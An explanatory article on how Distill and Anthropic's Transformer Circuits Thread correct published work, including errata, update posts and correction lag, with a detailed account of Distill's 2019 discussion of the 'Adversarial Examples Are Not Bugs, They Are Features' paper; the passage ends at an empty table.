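# Errata, research updates and commentary at Distill and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

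## The two venues and how their pages can be corrected

Distill was an online journal of machine learning research that closed to submissions in 2021. The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has posted its research since December 2021. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output. Chris Olah, a machine learning researcher, helped start both. They publish web pages instead of PDFs, so their work can be changed after publication. The people who ran the sites made use of this with public issue trackers, comment sections, correction notices and periodic update posts. Whether these methods work depends on how quickly a correction appears and who sees it.

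### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Olah and Shan Carter, both then in Google's deep learning group, Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017. Carter and Olah (2017) announced it in *Distill* as an independent organisation, with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research among the collaborators. Nielsen (2017), writing in *Distill* as a member of its steering committee, complained that most academic journals were stuck in the early 1900s, and hoped for articles in which readers could change a model and watch the result. The articles on Olah's personal blog had drawn more than two million reads when Olah told its readers that the deep learning pieces would now go to Distill (colah, 2017).

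Distill's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, gives the journal's dates as 2016 to 2021, counting the months it ran informally before its launch. The list of issues in Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* runs from Volume 1, Issue 9 to Volume 6, Issue 9, or September 2016 to September 2021, since issue numbers follow the months. The journal was always small, with twelve papers by August 2018 (Distill, 2018). Its editors were volunteers with research jobs elsewhere, and in July 2021, worn out, they announced a hiatus that has not ended.

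In March 2020 the editors tried a looser format called the "thread", a collection of short articles on one narrow topic, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields and a chat channel for discussion. The Circuits thread was an attempt to go through the roughly 10,000 neurons of a single image-recognition network, InceptionV1, one by one. *Zoom In*, which Olah wrote with Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov, Carter and others, most of them by then at OpenAI, opened the thread on 10 March. On the thread's front page, Distill called it a "living document" and asked readers to treat the contents as early exploratory research.

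Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applied the same programme to language models. Its first pages, a set of exercises and some rough video talks, appeared on 17 December 2021. Five days later, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presented the first full results, from a project that Olah led. The team explained on the thread's front page that it would earlier have submitted such work to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, the team followed the example of David Ha, a researcher who had published standalone websites for single projects.

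The choice of model is somewhat ironic, because the Transformer Circuits Thread belongs to one team at one company. In their farewell essay, Distill (2021), the journal's editors had praised Ha's sites for belonging to no particular author or institution, which made them neutral ground for collaborators from several places. Distill also had problems with independence, since its editors wrote a good share of its articles, but its rules barred them from handling the review of their own papers. At Anthropic, the team that writes the papers also runs the site and so decides what to correct on it.

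### The vocabulary of the papers

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights set in training, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents internally. Curves are a simple example. The Circuits researchers found neurons that detect curves in every vision model they had explored in detail.

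Many neurons stand for more than one feature. *Distill*, an account of *Zoom In* in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, mentions neurons that respond to both cars and dogs. Researchers explain such neurons by *superposition*, the idea that a network can represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap. A high activation in a car-and-dog neuron could mean either one, and an observer has to look at other neurons to find out which.

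A *transformer* is the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most other language models. At each point in a text, it gives a score to every possible next piece, called a *token*. A token is often a word with the space before it, so " Ralph" is one token, but "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph, with no space before it, splits into "R" and "alph".

A transformer's *attention heads* bring forward the information from earlier in the text that it needs to predict well. Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle the split just described. At the token "R", such a head draws on an earlier " Ralph" and makes "alph" more likely as the next token. In these patterns, which they called *skip-trigrams*, an earlier token A and the current token B together make C more likely to come next. For example, "keep" and a later "in" make "mind" more likely.

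A *sparse autoencoder* is a small second network used to undo superposition. Researchers train it to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If the activations mix cars and dogs, a good one would have a dictionary entry for each, and a photograph of a car would activate only the car entry. Anthropic's team applied the method to a one-layer transformer in October 2023 and to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called it a valuable tool in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*.

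### Six ways to revise a published page

| Channel | Who starts it | Where a reader meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silent edit | The authors, sometimes after a reader's tip | Nowhere on the page; at Distill, in the public file history |
| Dated edit | The authors | In the text, beside the date |
| Correction box | The authors; at Distill, moderators had a similar power | At the site of the error |
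| Attached comment | Other researchers or the authors | At the foot of the article |
| Discussion article | Outside researchers, with editors as hosts | On a separate page with its own title |
| Update post | The research team | On a new page, in the site's list and feed |

A *silent edit* normally removes the evidence of an error, but at Distill readers could still find it. Each article had its own repository on GitHub, a service that keeps every version of a set of files, and the editors pointed out in 2018 that readers could see how Goh's article on momentum, an optimisation method, had changed since it first appeared. Readers also submitted typo fixes as ready-made edits. *A Mathematical Framework* gives readers less information about its corrections. Its acknowledgements thank Ken Kahn for catching typos and Matthew Rahtz for reporting broken links, but don't include where the mistakes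 were or when they were fixed.

With a *dated edit*, the reader at least knows how old the revision is. Near the end of the same paper, Olah summarises the follow-up research "as of February 2023", so the summary doesn't cover later work.

Readers see a *correction box* when they reach the faulty material. *A Mathematical Framework* has one directly above a diagram, with a sentence on the fault and a pointer to a longer note further down. Authors usually have to volunteer such corrections, but if a reader raised a significant issue with a Distill article and the author did not address it, the journal's rules allowed it to display the issue in the article's margin. On a team's own site, the authors are also the publisher, and there is no separate moderator to do this.

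*Attached comments* on the Transformer Circuits Thread appear in a section headed "Comments & Replications". Elhage and colleagues credited the idea to the Circuits thread and to Distill's experiment with the *discussion article*, in which several researchers publish comments on one paper and its authors reply. Distill's front page lists its 2019 discussion article, on a paper about adversarial examples, as a separate publication with twelve named authors, and describes it as six comments from the community with responses from the original authors. Readers of a paper can find a comment more easily at the foot of its page, but a discussion article gives critics a publication that others can cite, which may be a better reason to write a critique.

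Anthropic's team has used the *update post* more regularly than any other channel. A Circuits Update collects short, preliminary notes on work in progress. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic relay of the site's feed, lists nineteen between May 2023 and June 2026, about one every two months, although the introduction above Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, still used the phrase "monthly updates". Anthropic also lists some on its company website, such as *Circuits Updates August 2024* (Anthropic, 2024). Other update posts concern a whole programme. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explained on 3 December 2026 why the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year.

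Update posts have two weaknesses as corrections. First, the authors ask readers in the standard introduction to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, so a correction in an update has less authority than the polished paper it corrects. Second, the update is on a different page from the paper. The July 2025 update, for instance, included a piece that revisited *A Mathematical Framework* three and a half years after its publication. Readers of the original learn of such a piece only if the authors have added a *forward notice*, a note on the old page that points to the new one.

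### Errata, reinterpretations and extensions

Later posts change earlier ones to different degrees, and not every change corrects a mistake. An *erratum* is a notice that something in a published work was wrong, together with the correct version. The box above the faulty diagram is an erratum. A bug in the team's own software had produced the wrong diagram, and Olah's note supplies a corrected one.

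In a *reinterpretation* the data stand, but the earlier explanation of them does not, or is in doubt. A case close to this concerns the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate this space, along with all the matrices that interact with it, and the model would behave exactly as before. It seemed to follow that no individual coordinate should have special significance. In March 2023 Anthropic's team reported that in practice some coordinates do, and provisionally blamed Adam, a common training algorithm, which normalises each dimension separately. The algebra was fine. What failed was the expectation about trained models that people had drawn from it. (Strictly, the earlier work here was a theory and not a set of measurements, so the definition fits a little loosely.)

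An *extension* adds to a result without withdrawing it. In July 2026 the team introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages the Jacobians from many token positions, weighting them equally. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, offered an improved version that October. They sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combine the Jacobians with learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts.

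The new version can be useful even if everything in the July paper is true. But it was made because some positions contribute noise that corrupts the old average, and a reader who had relied on the first lens might well take that as a correction. Whether a change is an extension or a mild reinterpretation is a matter of judgement, and authors have an obvious interest in calling it an extension.

### The stages of a correction

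Four dates matter in the life of a published error: the publication itself (t₀), the day someone notices the error (t₁), the day a correction goes up in public (t₂), and the day a particular reader learns of it (t₃). The *correction lag* is the time from publication to public correction:

correction lag = t₂ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁)

Suppose a paper appears in January, a reader spots a mistake in March, the authors post a correction in June, and a student who read the paper in February finds the correction in December. The correction lag is five months, two before anyone noticed the mistake and three after. The student's further wait, t₃ − t₂, is six months and needs separate treatment because it varies from reader to reader.

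The two parts of the lag have different causes. How long an error goes unnoticed depends on how many people check the work and whether they have the code and data to do it. After someone notices it, the delay depends mostly on the authors. Outsiders can seldom separate the two parts because the discovery date, t₁, is rarely public. Olah's undated note on the faulty diagram places the discovery of the bug only at some time after publication. For reinterpretations, t₁ may not be a single day, since doubts about an explanation tend to build up over several experiments.

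The choice of channel affects t₃ most. A silent edit gives the right version to people who first open the page after the change, but it doesn't alert earlier readers, who may have built on what they read. Researchers who follow the feed can learn of a correction from an update post on the day it appears, but a newcomer who reaches the old page through a citation will still find the error uncorrected. Reaching both groups requires changing the old page and announcing the change.

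## Distill's issue tracker and review after publication

Readers could report problems with Distill's articles in the GitHub repositories that held them. The editors counted these reports as a stage of peer review with no closing date. But they relied on volunteers to act on the reports, and the volunteers who ran the journal put it on hold in 2021.

### How an article became public

Authors began by creating a GitHub repository, which they could keep private, and emailing the editors. Distill then handled all its reviewing and editing through GitHub *issues*. An issue is a numbered thread attached to a repository, in which someone raises a problem and others reply until somebody closes it. When Distill published a paper, it made the repository public and moved it to its own GitHub account, so anyone could read what the referees had said. If a paper was rejected, its authors could decide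 whether to share the reviews.

Editors usually took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission was a fit, and peer review took another one to three months. In the final stage, after publication, subject experts and people building on the work could raise new concerns. In a footer headed "Updates and Corrections", the editors asked readers who saw a mistake to open an issue. Readers could also send a fix as a *pull request*, which someone with the right permissions can accept or refuse.

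The number of errors left for readers to find depended on what the reviewers had checked. Distill's reviewer worksheet had eleven questions, each scored from one to five. Five were about communication, one about the significance of the work, and five about scientific correctness and integrity. Reviewers judged, for example, whether the claims were well supported and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. As is normal in peer review, they did not have to replicate anything themselves, so a paper could score well with a wrong equation in it.

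Some articles made checking easier with notebooks, which let readers rerun the code behind a diagram in the browser. In August 2018, Distill's editors reported that over 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who had viewed the articles. Most were probably curious rather than checking the work, but 6,000 is far more people than referee a paper.

### The margin rule

Moderators were supposed to look after the issues that readers opened. Their strongest power was to display a significant, unaddressed issue in the article's margin. For example, if a reader showed that a proof failed and the author never replied, the moderators could put the objection beside the proof, where new readers would see it, without the author's agreement.

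On paper this is a better remedy than most journals offer. But Distill set no deadline for the author's reply and no test for which issues were significant, and the moderators could choose not to act even when both conditions held. There is no known case of Distill displaying an issue in this way, though confirming that would require checking every article's margins. If the moderators never used the power, authors may have dealt with all the serious complaints, or nobody may have been tracking which complaints had gone unanswered.

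### What readers found in the momentum article

The editors used Gabriel Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) as their example of the system at work. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, reduces a model's error in repeated small steps. Momentum carries part of the earlier steps into each new one, so the process moves more like a heavy ball rolling downhill. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much is carried over.

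Goh describes in some detail in the acknowledgements who corrected what. An anonymous referee, Reviewer B, found two non-trivial errors in the manuscript, and Goh links to the discussion of them. On GitHub, Osemwaro Pedro spotted an off-by-one error in an equation, and Dan Schmidt fixed typos and grammar throughout the article. Both sets of corrections presumably came after publication, when the repository became public. Goh also links to a discussion with a user called derifatives, next to the two referees' reports.

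This is more credit than most authors give to people who find their mistakes. But the acknowledgements have no dates, so readers can't tell how long any of the corrections took. Goh also doesn't identify the equation that Pedro corrected, so someone who used the faulty version in 2017 could read the acknowledgements without learning that it had changed. The footer links to a history of every change since publication, but a reader would have to go through all of it, including typo fixes, to find the correction to the equation.

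At least two slips remain in the mathematics. In a footnote, Goh gives momentum's convergence rate as 2√β when the two eigenvalues that govern it are complex. The correct rate is √β, because the eigenvalues are equal in magnitude and their product is β. Momentum converges only when this rate is below 1. At β = 0.99, which Goh recommends for hard problems, √β is about 0.995 but 2√β is about 1.99, so the footnote's formula wrongly implies that momentum diverges.

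The other slip is a wrong sign. Goh rewrites momentum as the starting point plus a weighted sum of all the gradients so far, but the sum should be subtracted. Setting β to 0 shows the error, because the formula should then reduce to ordinary gradient descent but instead gives gradient ascent.

Neither slip affects the article's conclusions, because the main text has the correct condition for convergence and the argument that uses the rewritten formula works for weights of either sign. Review after publication should be good at catching such errors, since a reader who tries to use the formula will notice quickly. Neither formula has a note beside it about the problem.

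Some criticism never reached the tracker. In the spring of 2025, users discussed Goh's article on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. A user called shoo had experimented with the article's first interactive example, which runs for 150 steps, and found it hard to make momentum settle at the minimum within 50 steps. Two standard methods from a scientific software library reached the minimum with 43 and 34 evaluations of the function. Another user, ekelsen, objected that the comparison would not hold for a real neural network.

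Goh had compared momentum with plain gradient descent, so shoo's result limits what can be learned from the example but doesn't show an error in it. The result would have made a useful note beside the diagram, but it appeared eight years after the article, on another site where readers of the article have no reason to look.

### Open issues across the journal

A copy of Distill's repository list from June 2024 gives a rough idea of how many issues were left open. The journal had 55 repositories on GitHub, and the copy has open-issue counts for 30 of them. Three of these hold software or a sample article. The other 27 hold articles and editorials, and they had 122 open issues in total. The median was three, and only four repositories had none.

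| Article | Open issues, June 2024 | Last change to the repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Introduction to graph neural networks | 20 | April 2022 |
| *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* | 19 | January 2023 |
| *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* | 9 | December 2022 |
| *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* | 8 | October 2021 |
| Differentiable image parameterizations | 8 | July 2022 |

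The top two articles, both introductions to established subjects, account for almost a third of the total. The more likely reason seems to be that they drew more readers who worked through every step, though they may contain more mistakes than the research papers. An article can have few issues listed because few people checked it.

These figures don't amount to 122 uncorrected errors, because an open issue may be a question, a suggestion or a leftover from the review before publication. The list leaves out resolved and closed issues. It also gives no dates for individual issues, so it can't show how long authors took to respond. No one seems to have published comparable response times for several Distill articles.

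The date of a repository's last change doesn't reliably show when an article was corrected. Of the 27 repositories, 26 changed after the journal went on hold, but six of them had their latest change within the same two hours on 9 December 2022. That is more likely to be an automatic software update than six scientific corrections. The many open pull requests probably have a similar origin, since the repository with the most, 29, is the sample article, which has no findings to correct.

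### Why the editors stopped

By August 2018, Distill's papers had drawn over a million readers and averaged 23 citations each. But its editors could spend 20 to 80 hours helping with a single article. They admitted that they were badly over capacity and that some authors' reviews had been slow and indecisive. They dropped their policy of mentoring authors and set up a procedure for bringing in outside editors when there was a conflict of interest.

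On 2 July 2021, Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they might extend indefinitely. Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors blamed this partly on conflicting goals. An editor who spent weeks improving a paper in effect became the author's ally, but then had to decide whether to reject it. Some editors contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have rewarded their work but disqualified them as independent judges.

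Distill's editors had also come to doubt that a journal was the right structure. They argued that peer review burdens everyone involved and that it isn't clear how well it catches errors. For every paper on which the public needs protection from misinformation, thousands will be read only by a handful of specialists, the same people who would have to review them. The editors thought it would be better to concentrate on controversial and important papers. They based this on the journal's discussion format, where they had seen reviewers put in orders of magnitude more effort because the community cared about the result and treated the review as a contribution.

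For most other papers, the editors favoured self-publication. Authors who publish their own work can do so quickly and in any format. They also have a strong motive to ask colleagues for informal reviews, which tend to be more useful than comments from an overworked stranger. In the 2025 thread on frontpage, Olah wrote that he deeply regretted running Distill to the expectations of a scientific journal when it could have had the freedom of a blog.

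The case against formal review is weaker for catching errors than for the other things the editors discussed. In Goh's article, a referee caught two non-trivial mistakes before readers could rely on them. The only mathematical error he credits a reader with finding was an off-by-one error. This is one article, and a best case by Olah's account, so it doesn't show how well review works in general. But informal review depends on colleagues who are willing to be critical, and the editors gave no figures on how many errors those colleagues catch.

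Their argument is also mostly about review before publication. Authors have good reason to seek comments on a draft, because these improve a paper that will carry their name. Once the paper is out, a correction brings them less benefit and some embarrassment, so the incentives that make self-publication attractive may later discourage correction.

### What a journal adds, and what happens when it closes

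A journal can put someone other than the author in charge of complaints, whereas a critic of a self-published paper has nobody to appeal to if the author ignores a fair complaint. Distill's margin rule extended some of the independence of peer review past publication.

Distill also registered a DOI for each article, a permanent identifier that lets libraries, critics and other authors find and cite it. The DOI doesn't identify a version, so a citation of Goh's article by DOI alone won't show whether the person citing it read the text from before or after Pedro's fix.

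The duty to respond was the weakest of these protections. Distill set no deadline for authors to answer an issue, and it described its policies on ethics complaints as still under development. Unanswered questions were listed publicly next to the authors' work, which can put effective social pressure on them to respond while people are watching.

In the thread on frontpage, a reader called burning_hamster also argued for keeping the journal, because formal review had created a brand and this reader could recommend any Distill article to trainees without checking it first. That helps beginners who can't judge the mathematics. It also makes uncorrected errors more harmful, since the people who trust the brand most are the least likely to notice a wrong sign.

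In the 2021 announcement, the editors said that the journal would still process papers already under review and that its threads could continue to grow. They did not explain who would moderate reader reports during the break. They had considered handing the journal to other people but wanted to preserve its original character. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) described Distill as having no successor.

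As a result, readers can still follow the footer to GitHub and open an issue, but the arrangement for dealing with errors has ended. Readers can also submit a correction as a pull request, which changes the article only if someone with access to the journal's account accepts it. Distill transferred repositories to that account to preserve them, which may have made corrections harder for authors without access. The announcement of the hiatus has the same footer and had two open issues by June 2024.

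Distill's articles are reasonably safe from being lost. Its *Information for Archivists & Librarians* mentions copies at the Internet Archive, and the editors had intended to look into joining LOCKSS, a preservation network run by libraries. However, archived copies keep any mistakes in the originals. The journal's licence allows anyone to publish a corrected copy with credit to the author, so a reader could fix Goh's footnote without the moderators' permission, but the corrected copy would be on a different page and the DOI would still lead to the old one.

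## Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples

In August 2019, Distill published six comments on a much-debated paper about *adversarial examples*, with replies from its authors. Adversarial examples are inputs altered very slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. For example, a network may classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, even though the photograph looks unchanged to a person. Two of the commenters repeated the paper's central experiment and got the same kind of result, so the discussion corrected little in the data. It mainly narrowed the conclusions that readers could draw, and the authors revised their paper six days later.

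### The claim about non-robust features

On 6 May 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because images contain patterns that help to predict the right label but are too faint for people to notice. A network trained only for accuracy will use these patterns along with the obvious ones, and an attacker can reverse the faint ones without changing anything a person would see. Researchers had previously mostly treated adversarial examples as faults in the network, such as *overfitting*, in which a network learns accidents of its training images instead of patterns that hold for new ones.

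On this account, a network that mistakes an altered image of a dog for a cat is responding to real evidence for the label "cat" that people don't see. Better training methods might fix overfitting, but they wouldn't stop a network from using patterns that help it classify images correctly.

The authors, all at MIT, made the idea precise for a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They used "feature" more broadly than interpretability researchers usually do, for any function f that turns an image x into a number, whether or not a network represents it. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label, so that y · f(x) is positive on average. It is *robustly useful* if the average stays above some positive number γ even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

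average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful but *non-robust* feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can alter it to indicate the wrong class. An animal's overall shape is probably robust, because any large change to it would be obvious, but a faint texture spread over thousands of pixels may not be.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The central experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and ships. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier. They then picked a target class for each training image and altered the image until the classifier put it in that class. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps toward the target and keeps the result within a fixed distance of the original.

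Next, they relabelled each altered image as its target class. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "frog". They trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels. If the tiny changes had reflected only quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have learned nothing useful about real frogs.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet images |
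| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet has larger photographs in nine broad classes. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either dataset, so the networks had learned something about the real classes from images that seemed mislabelled.

In the version with fixed targets, each class takes the next class's label, so all the dogs become "frogs". This is a harder test because the visible shape of a dog now always goes with the label "frog", and a network that relied on shapes would misclassify real dogs. The CIFAR-10 network gave the true label for 43.7% of test images and the shifted label for 16.2%, so it had apparently relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones.

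"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also describes a second experiment, which used a training set that kept mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on this set produced a network that was right on 85.4% of clean images and 48.2% of slightly attacked ones. A network trained on the original images was right on 4.5% under the same attack. This is good evidence that the data, and not just the training method, affects how vulnerable a network is.

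The paper's title made a stronger claim than these results support. The experiments show that some adversarial examples contain useful features, but they can't show that all do. Ten days after the paper appeared, Cai (2019) wrote on the technology site Synced that the relabelling experiment had proved the use of only non-robust features.

### How Distill organised the comments

Ferenc Huszár, who wrote discussions of papers on a personal blog, suggested the format to Distill's editors. The editors wanted to give researchers more reason to spend time on other people's work, and to let everyone respond before the final version went online. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), Olah edited the comments and ran the process, and Ludwig Schubert assembled the pages. Distill invited some people because they were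 already investigating the results and others for their expertise.

Six people wrote the six comments. Gabriel Goh wrote two, and Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks wrote one together. The MIT authors answered all of them in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). The comments and responses appeared on 6 August, 92 days after the paper.

Each comment has its own title and DOI, and at least one later paper, *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020), cites Preetum Nakkiran's comment as an ordinary Distill article. The citation for the whole discussion gives the critics less prominence. It lists all twelve participants alphabetically, so the criticism is cited under the name of Logan Engstrom, who co-wrote the paper being criticized.

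Some commenters spent weeks on the work. Goh and Nakkiran each rewrote the relabelling experiment and reproduced it, and nobody reported a failed replication. The authors had made this easier by releasing their code, models and datasets. The two replications weren't entirely independent, since Goh and Nakkiran both worked with OpenAI and thanked each other for technical discussion. Nakkiran also thanked Olah, the discussion's editor, for motivating the work. But Goh and Nakkiran had both been sceptical and had little reason to make the experiment succeed, so their results still strongly support the paper.

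The paper also went through ordinary peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which published the three referees' reports (NeurIPS, 2019). The reports consist mostly of questions and requests for clearer explanations. One referee asked how much the relabelling result depended on the size of the changes to the images. None of the referees reported running any experiments. Distill's editors later cited this kind of difference in effort when they argued against reviewing every paper. However, they had chosen a paper that people were already arguing about, and some of the critics had started work before the invitation.

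### Nakkiran's adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set out to make adversarial examples that contain no useful features. PGD doesn't guarantee this, because the steps that push an image toward a class may add real evidence for that class. For example, to make a network classify a dog as a plane, PGD might turn the picture slightly bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky, and a second network trained on such pictures could learn to associate that blue with planes.

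To remove such evidence, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task, each from a different random start. For a target network f and ten helpers fᵢ, he looked for a small change to the image x that minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The loss L is lower when a network gives more weight to the class in question. The first term therefore pushes f toward the wrong answer, while the second keeps the helpers' answers correct. The second term also discourages adding real evidence for a plane, because that would push the helpers toward the wrong answer too. The remaining changes should exploit peculiarities of f.

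He then tested whether the altered images fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. He ran everything under two limits on the attacker, one on the change to any single pixel (L∞) and one on the size of the change across the whole image (L₂).

| Limit and method | Fools f | Fools a new network | Trained network gives true label | Trained network gives shifted label |
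| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L∞, PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L₂, PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L₂, Nakkiran's method | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's images fooled the original network, f, almost as often as the PGD images did, but they rarely fooled a new network. A network trained on them learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels, as a person would, and its accuracy on the true classes was below chance. So both kinds of adversarial example exist, and the method of attack determines which kind it produces.

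Nakkiran also built a task that, he argued, had no non-robust features. The images were all black or all white with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% had the wrong label. Pixel values lay within 0.1 of +1 or −1, so a simple brightness test could still tell black from white after any change smaller than 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including most of the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its output on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, which suggests that memorising the wrong labels caused the weakness.

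In their reply, the MIT authors accepted both results. They had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, they wrote, only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this, and fixing every bug would still leave the problem partly unsolved. They also used his images to support a related argument, that adversarial examples fool several networks when those networks have learned the same faint features. His images contain no such features and, as expected under this argument, don't fool other networks.

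One of their counterarguments is weaker. They suggested that if PGD had leaked only a little useful information into the images, the trained network would have relied mainly on the visible shapes, and they cited their own figures of 43.7% for true labels and 16.2% for shifted ones. But in Nakkiran's PGD run with the L∞ limit, the network did rely mainly on the shapes, scoring 40.4% for shifted labels and 23.7% for true ones. They did not discuss this result. The experiments aren't directly comparable, because he used different attack settings, including an L₂ limit five times theirs. The 23.7% is still far above the 2.5% from his own method, so the PGD images must have contained useful features. Whether a network relies mainly on those features seems to depend on the details of the attack.

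They also did not answer Nakkiran's objection that their definition of a non-robust feature was vacuous. He pointed out that for any robust feature, one can define another function with the same values on real images but different values right next to them. By the paper's definition, this second function is useful and non-robust. Every collection of images therefore has non-robust features, so finding some in CIFAR-10 does not distinguish it from any other collection.

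Finally, Nakkiran used the original experiment to describe an attack on training data. A network trained on dogs altered toward "frog" and labelled "frog" learns to recognise real frogs. If an attacker alters the dogs in the same way but leaves them labelled "dog", the network should learn to call a real frog a "dog". By the original figures, an attacker could cause this kind of error 43.7% of the time by making invisible changes to the CIFAR-10 training images.

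### Goh's test for leaking robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested another way a new network might learn about real images from the relabelled ones. PGD could add a faint trace of an ordinary, robust feature, and the network could learn from that instead of from a non-robust one.

The MIT researchers explained the problem with a small example. Suppose a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the attacker can't turn a cat's value into a dog's. If the images are then given random labels and each one is pushed toward its new label, the images labelled "cat" are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. For images labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The difference is slight, but a network could learn from it that higher values mean "cat", which is true of real images.

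With fixed targets this can't happen. Every cat gets the label "dog" but its value falls only to 0.9, so the network learns that high values mean "dog" and misclassifies real cats.

To measure the leakage, Goh took ten features from a simple attack-resistant classifier. Each was a weighted sum of pixel values, so he could calculate exactly how far an attacker could change it. He trained a new classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features, then tested it on clean images. The new classifier scored 23.5% with random targets, above the 10% expected from guessing, and 6.81% with fixed targets. Robust features therefore leaked in the random version, perhaps more than this test showed, since features more complicated than a weighted sum could carry more information. Goh found no leakage in the fixed version and concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of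 the accuracy in that version, as the paper had claimed.

Goh's comment still gives the first result as 23.5% "out of 88%", which is probably an error. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% for random targets on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Goh may have read the wrong column or used a figure from his own replication without saying so. If 63.3% is the right comparison, the ten features reached 37% of the full accuracy instead of 27%, which strengthens his warning about the random version.

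The authors agreed with the warning and replied that it had been one of their main reasons for including the fixed version. But the original paper had described robust features in the random version as uncorrelated with the new labels, and therefore useless for classification. An equation set the correlation to exactly zero, with a footnote that the procedure only approximated this. Their revision, the closest thing to an erratum in the discussion, changed the equation to "approximately zero", added that a slight correlation could remain and cited Goh.

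### The other four comments

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features among weighted sums of pixels. An attack reduces the usefulness of a weighted sum by an amount that grows with the sum's sensitivity and the attack's size. When Goh split images of trucks and frogs into basic components, he found none that was both very useful and very fragile, so he constructed some. Adding up many weak, fragile components gave the kind of feature Ilyas et al. had in mind. But mixing a robust, useful component with a fragile, useless one also satisfied their definition, although all the usefulness came from the robust component.

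Ilyas et al. accepted that their definition allowed such a mixture, but their experiment had already ruled it out as an explanation. PGD would have changed only the useless part. With fixed targets, the useful part would then have been paired with the wrong label, and the network would have failed on clean images. Goh had made the same observation.

Eric Wallace found that a network can also learn from other kinds of wrong labels. He trained networks on another network's mistakes on its training images, or on its predictions for an unrelated set of images, and both did better than chance on the real task. This suggested that adversarial changes might not be essential to the original result. The new network may have been copying the old one through its labels, a process called distillation.

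The authors replied that the new network could have a different architecture from the old one, so it couldn't be copying the old one's weights. It could copy the features, but that was what they had hypothesized. For example, if the first network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network will learn the same association, which is often correct. The copied features must also work on real images, or the second network would do badly on them. This seems a good answer, although Wallace's results show that the effect is more general than the paper's title suggests.

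Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that non-robust features are a special case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that fail when conditions change. They warned that training models to resist tiny changes to their inputs can make other weaknesses worse, citing a case where it reduced accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. The original authors agreed that researchers should study a wider range of changes.

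Reiichiro Nakano found that attack-resistant networks are better at *style transfer*, which redraws one image in the style of another. People had previously used an older network, VGG, for this. The authors ran further tests and found that VGG's early layers were almost as robust as those of an attack-resistant network, which may explain why VGG had worked.

### How much the discussion corrected

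| Comment | Response from the authors | Type of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
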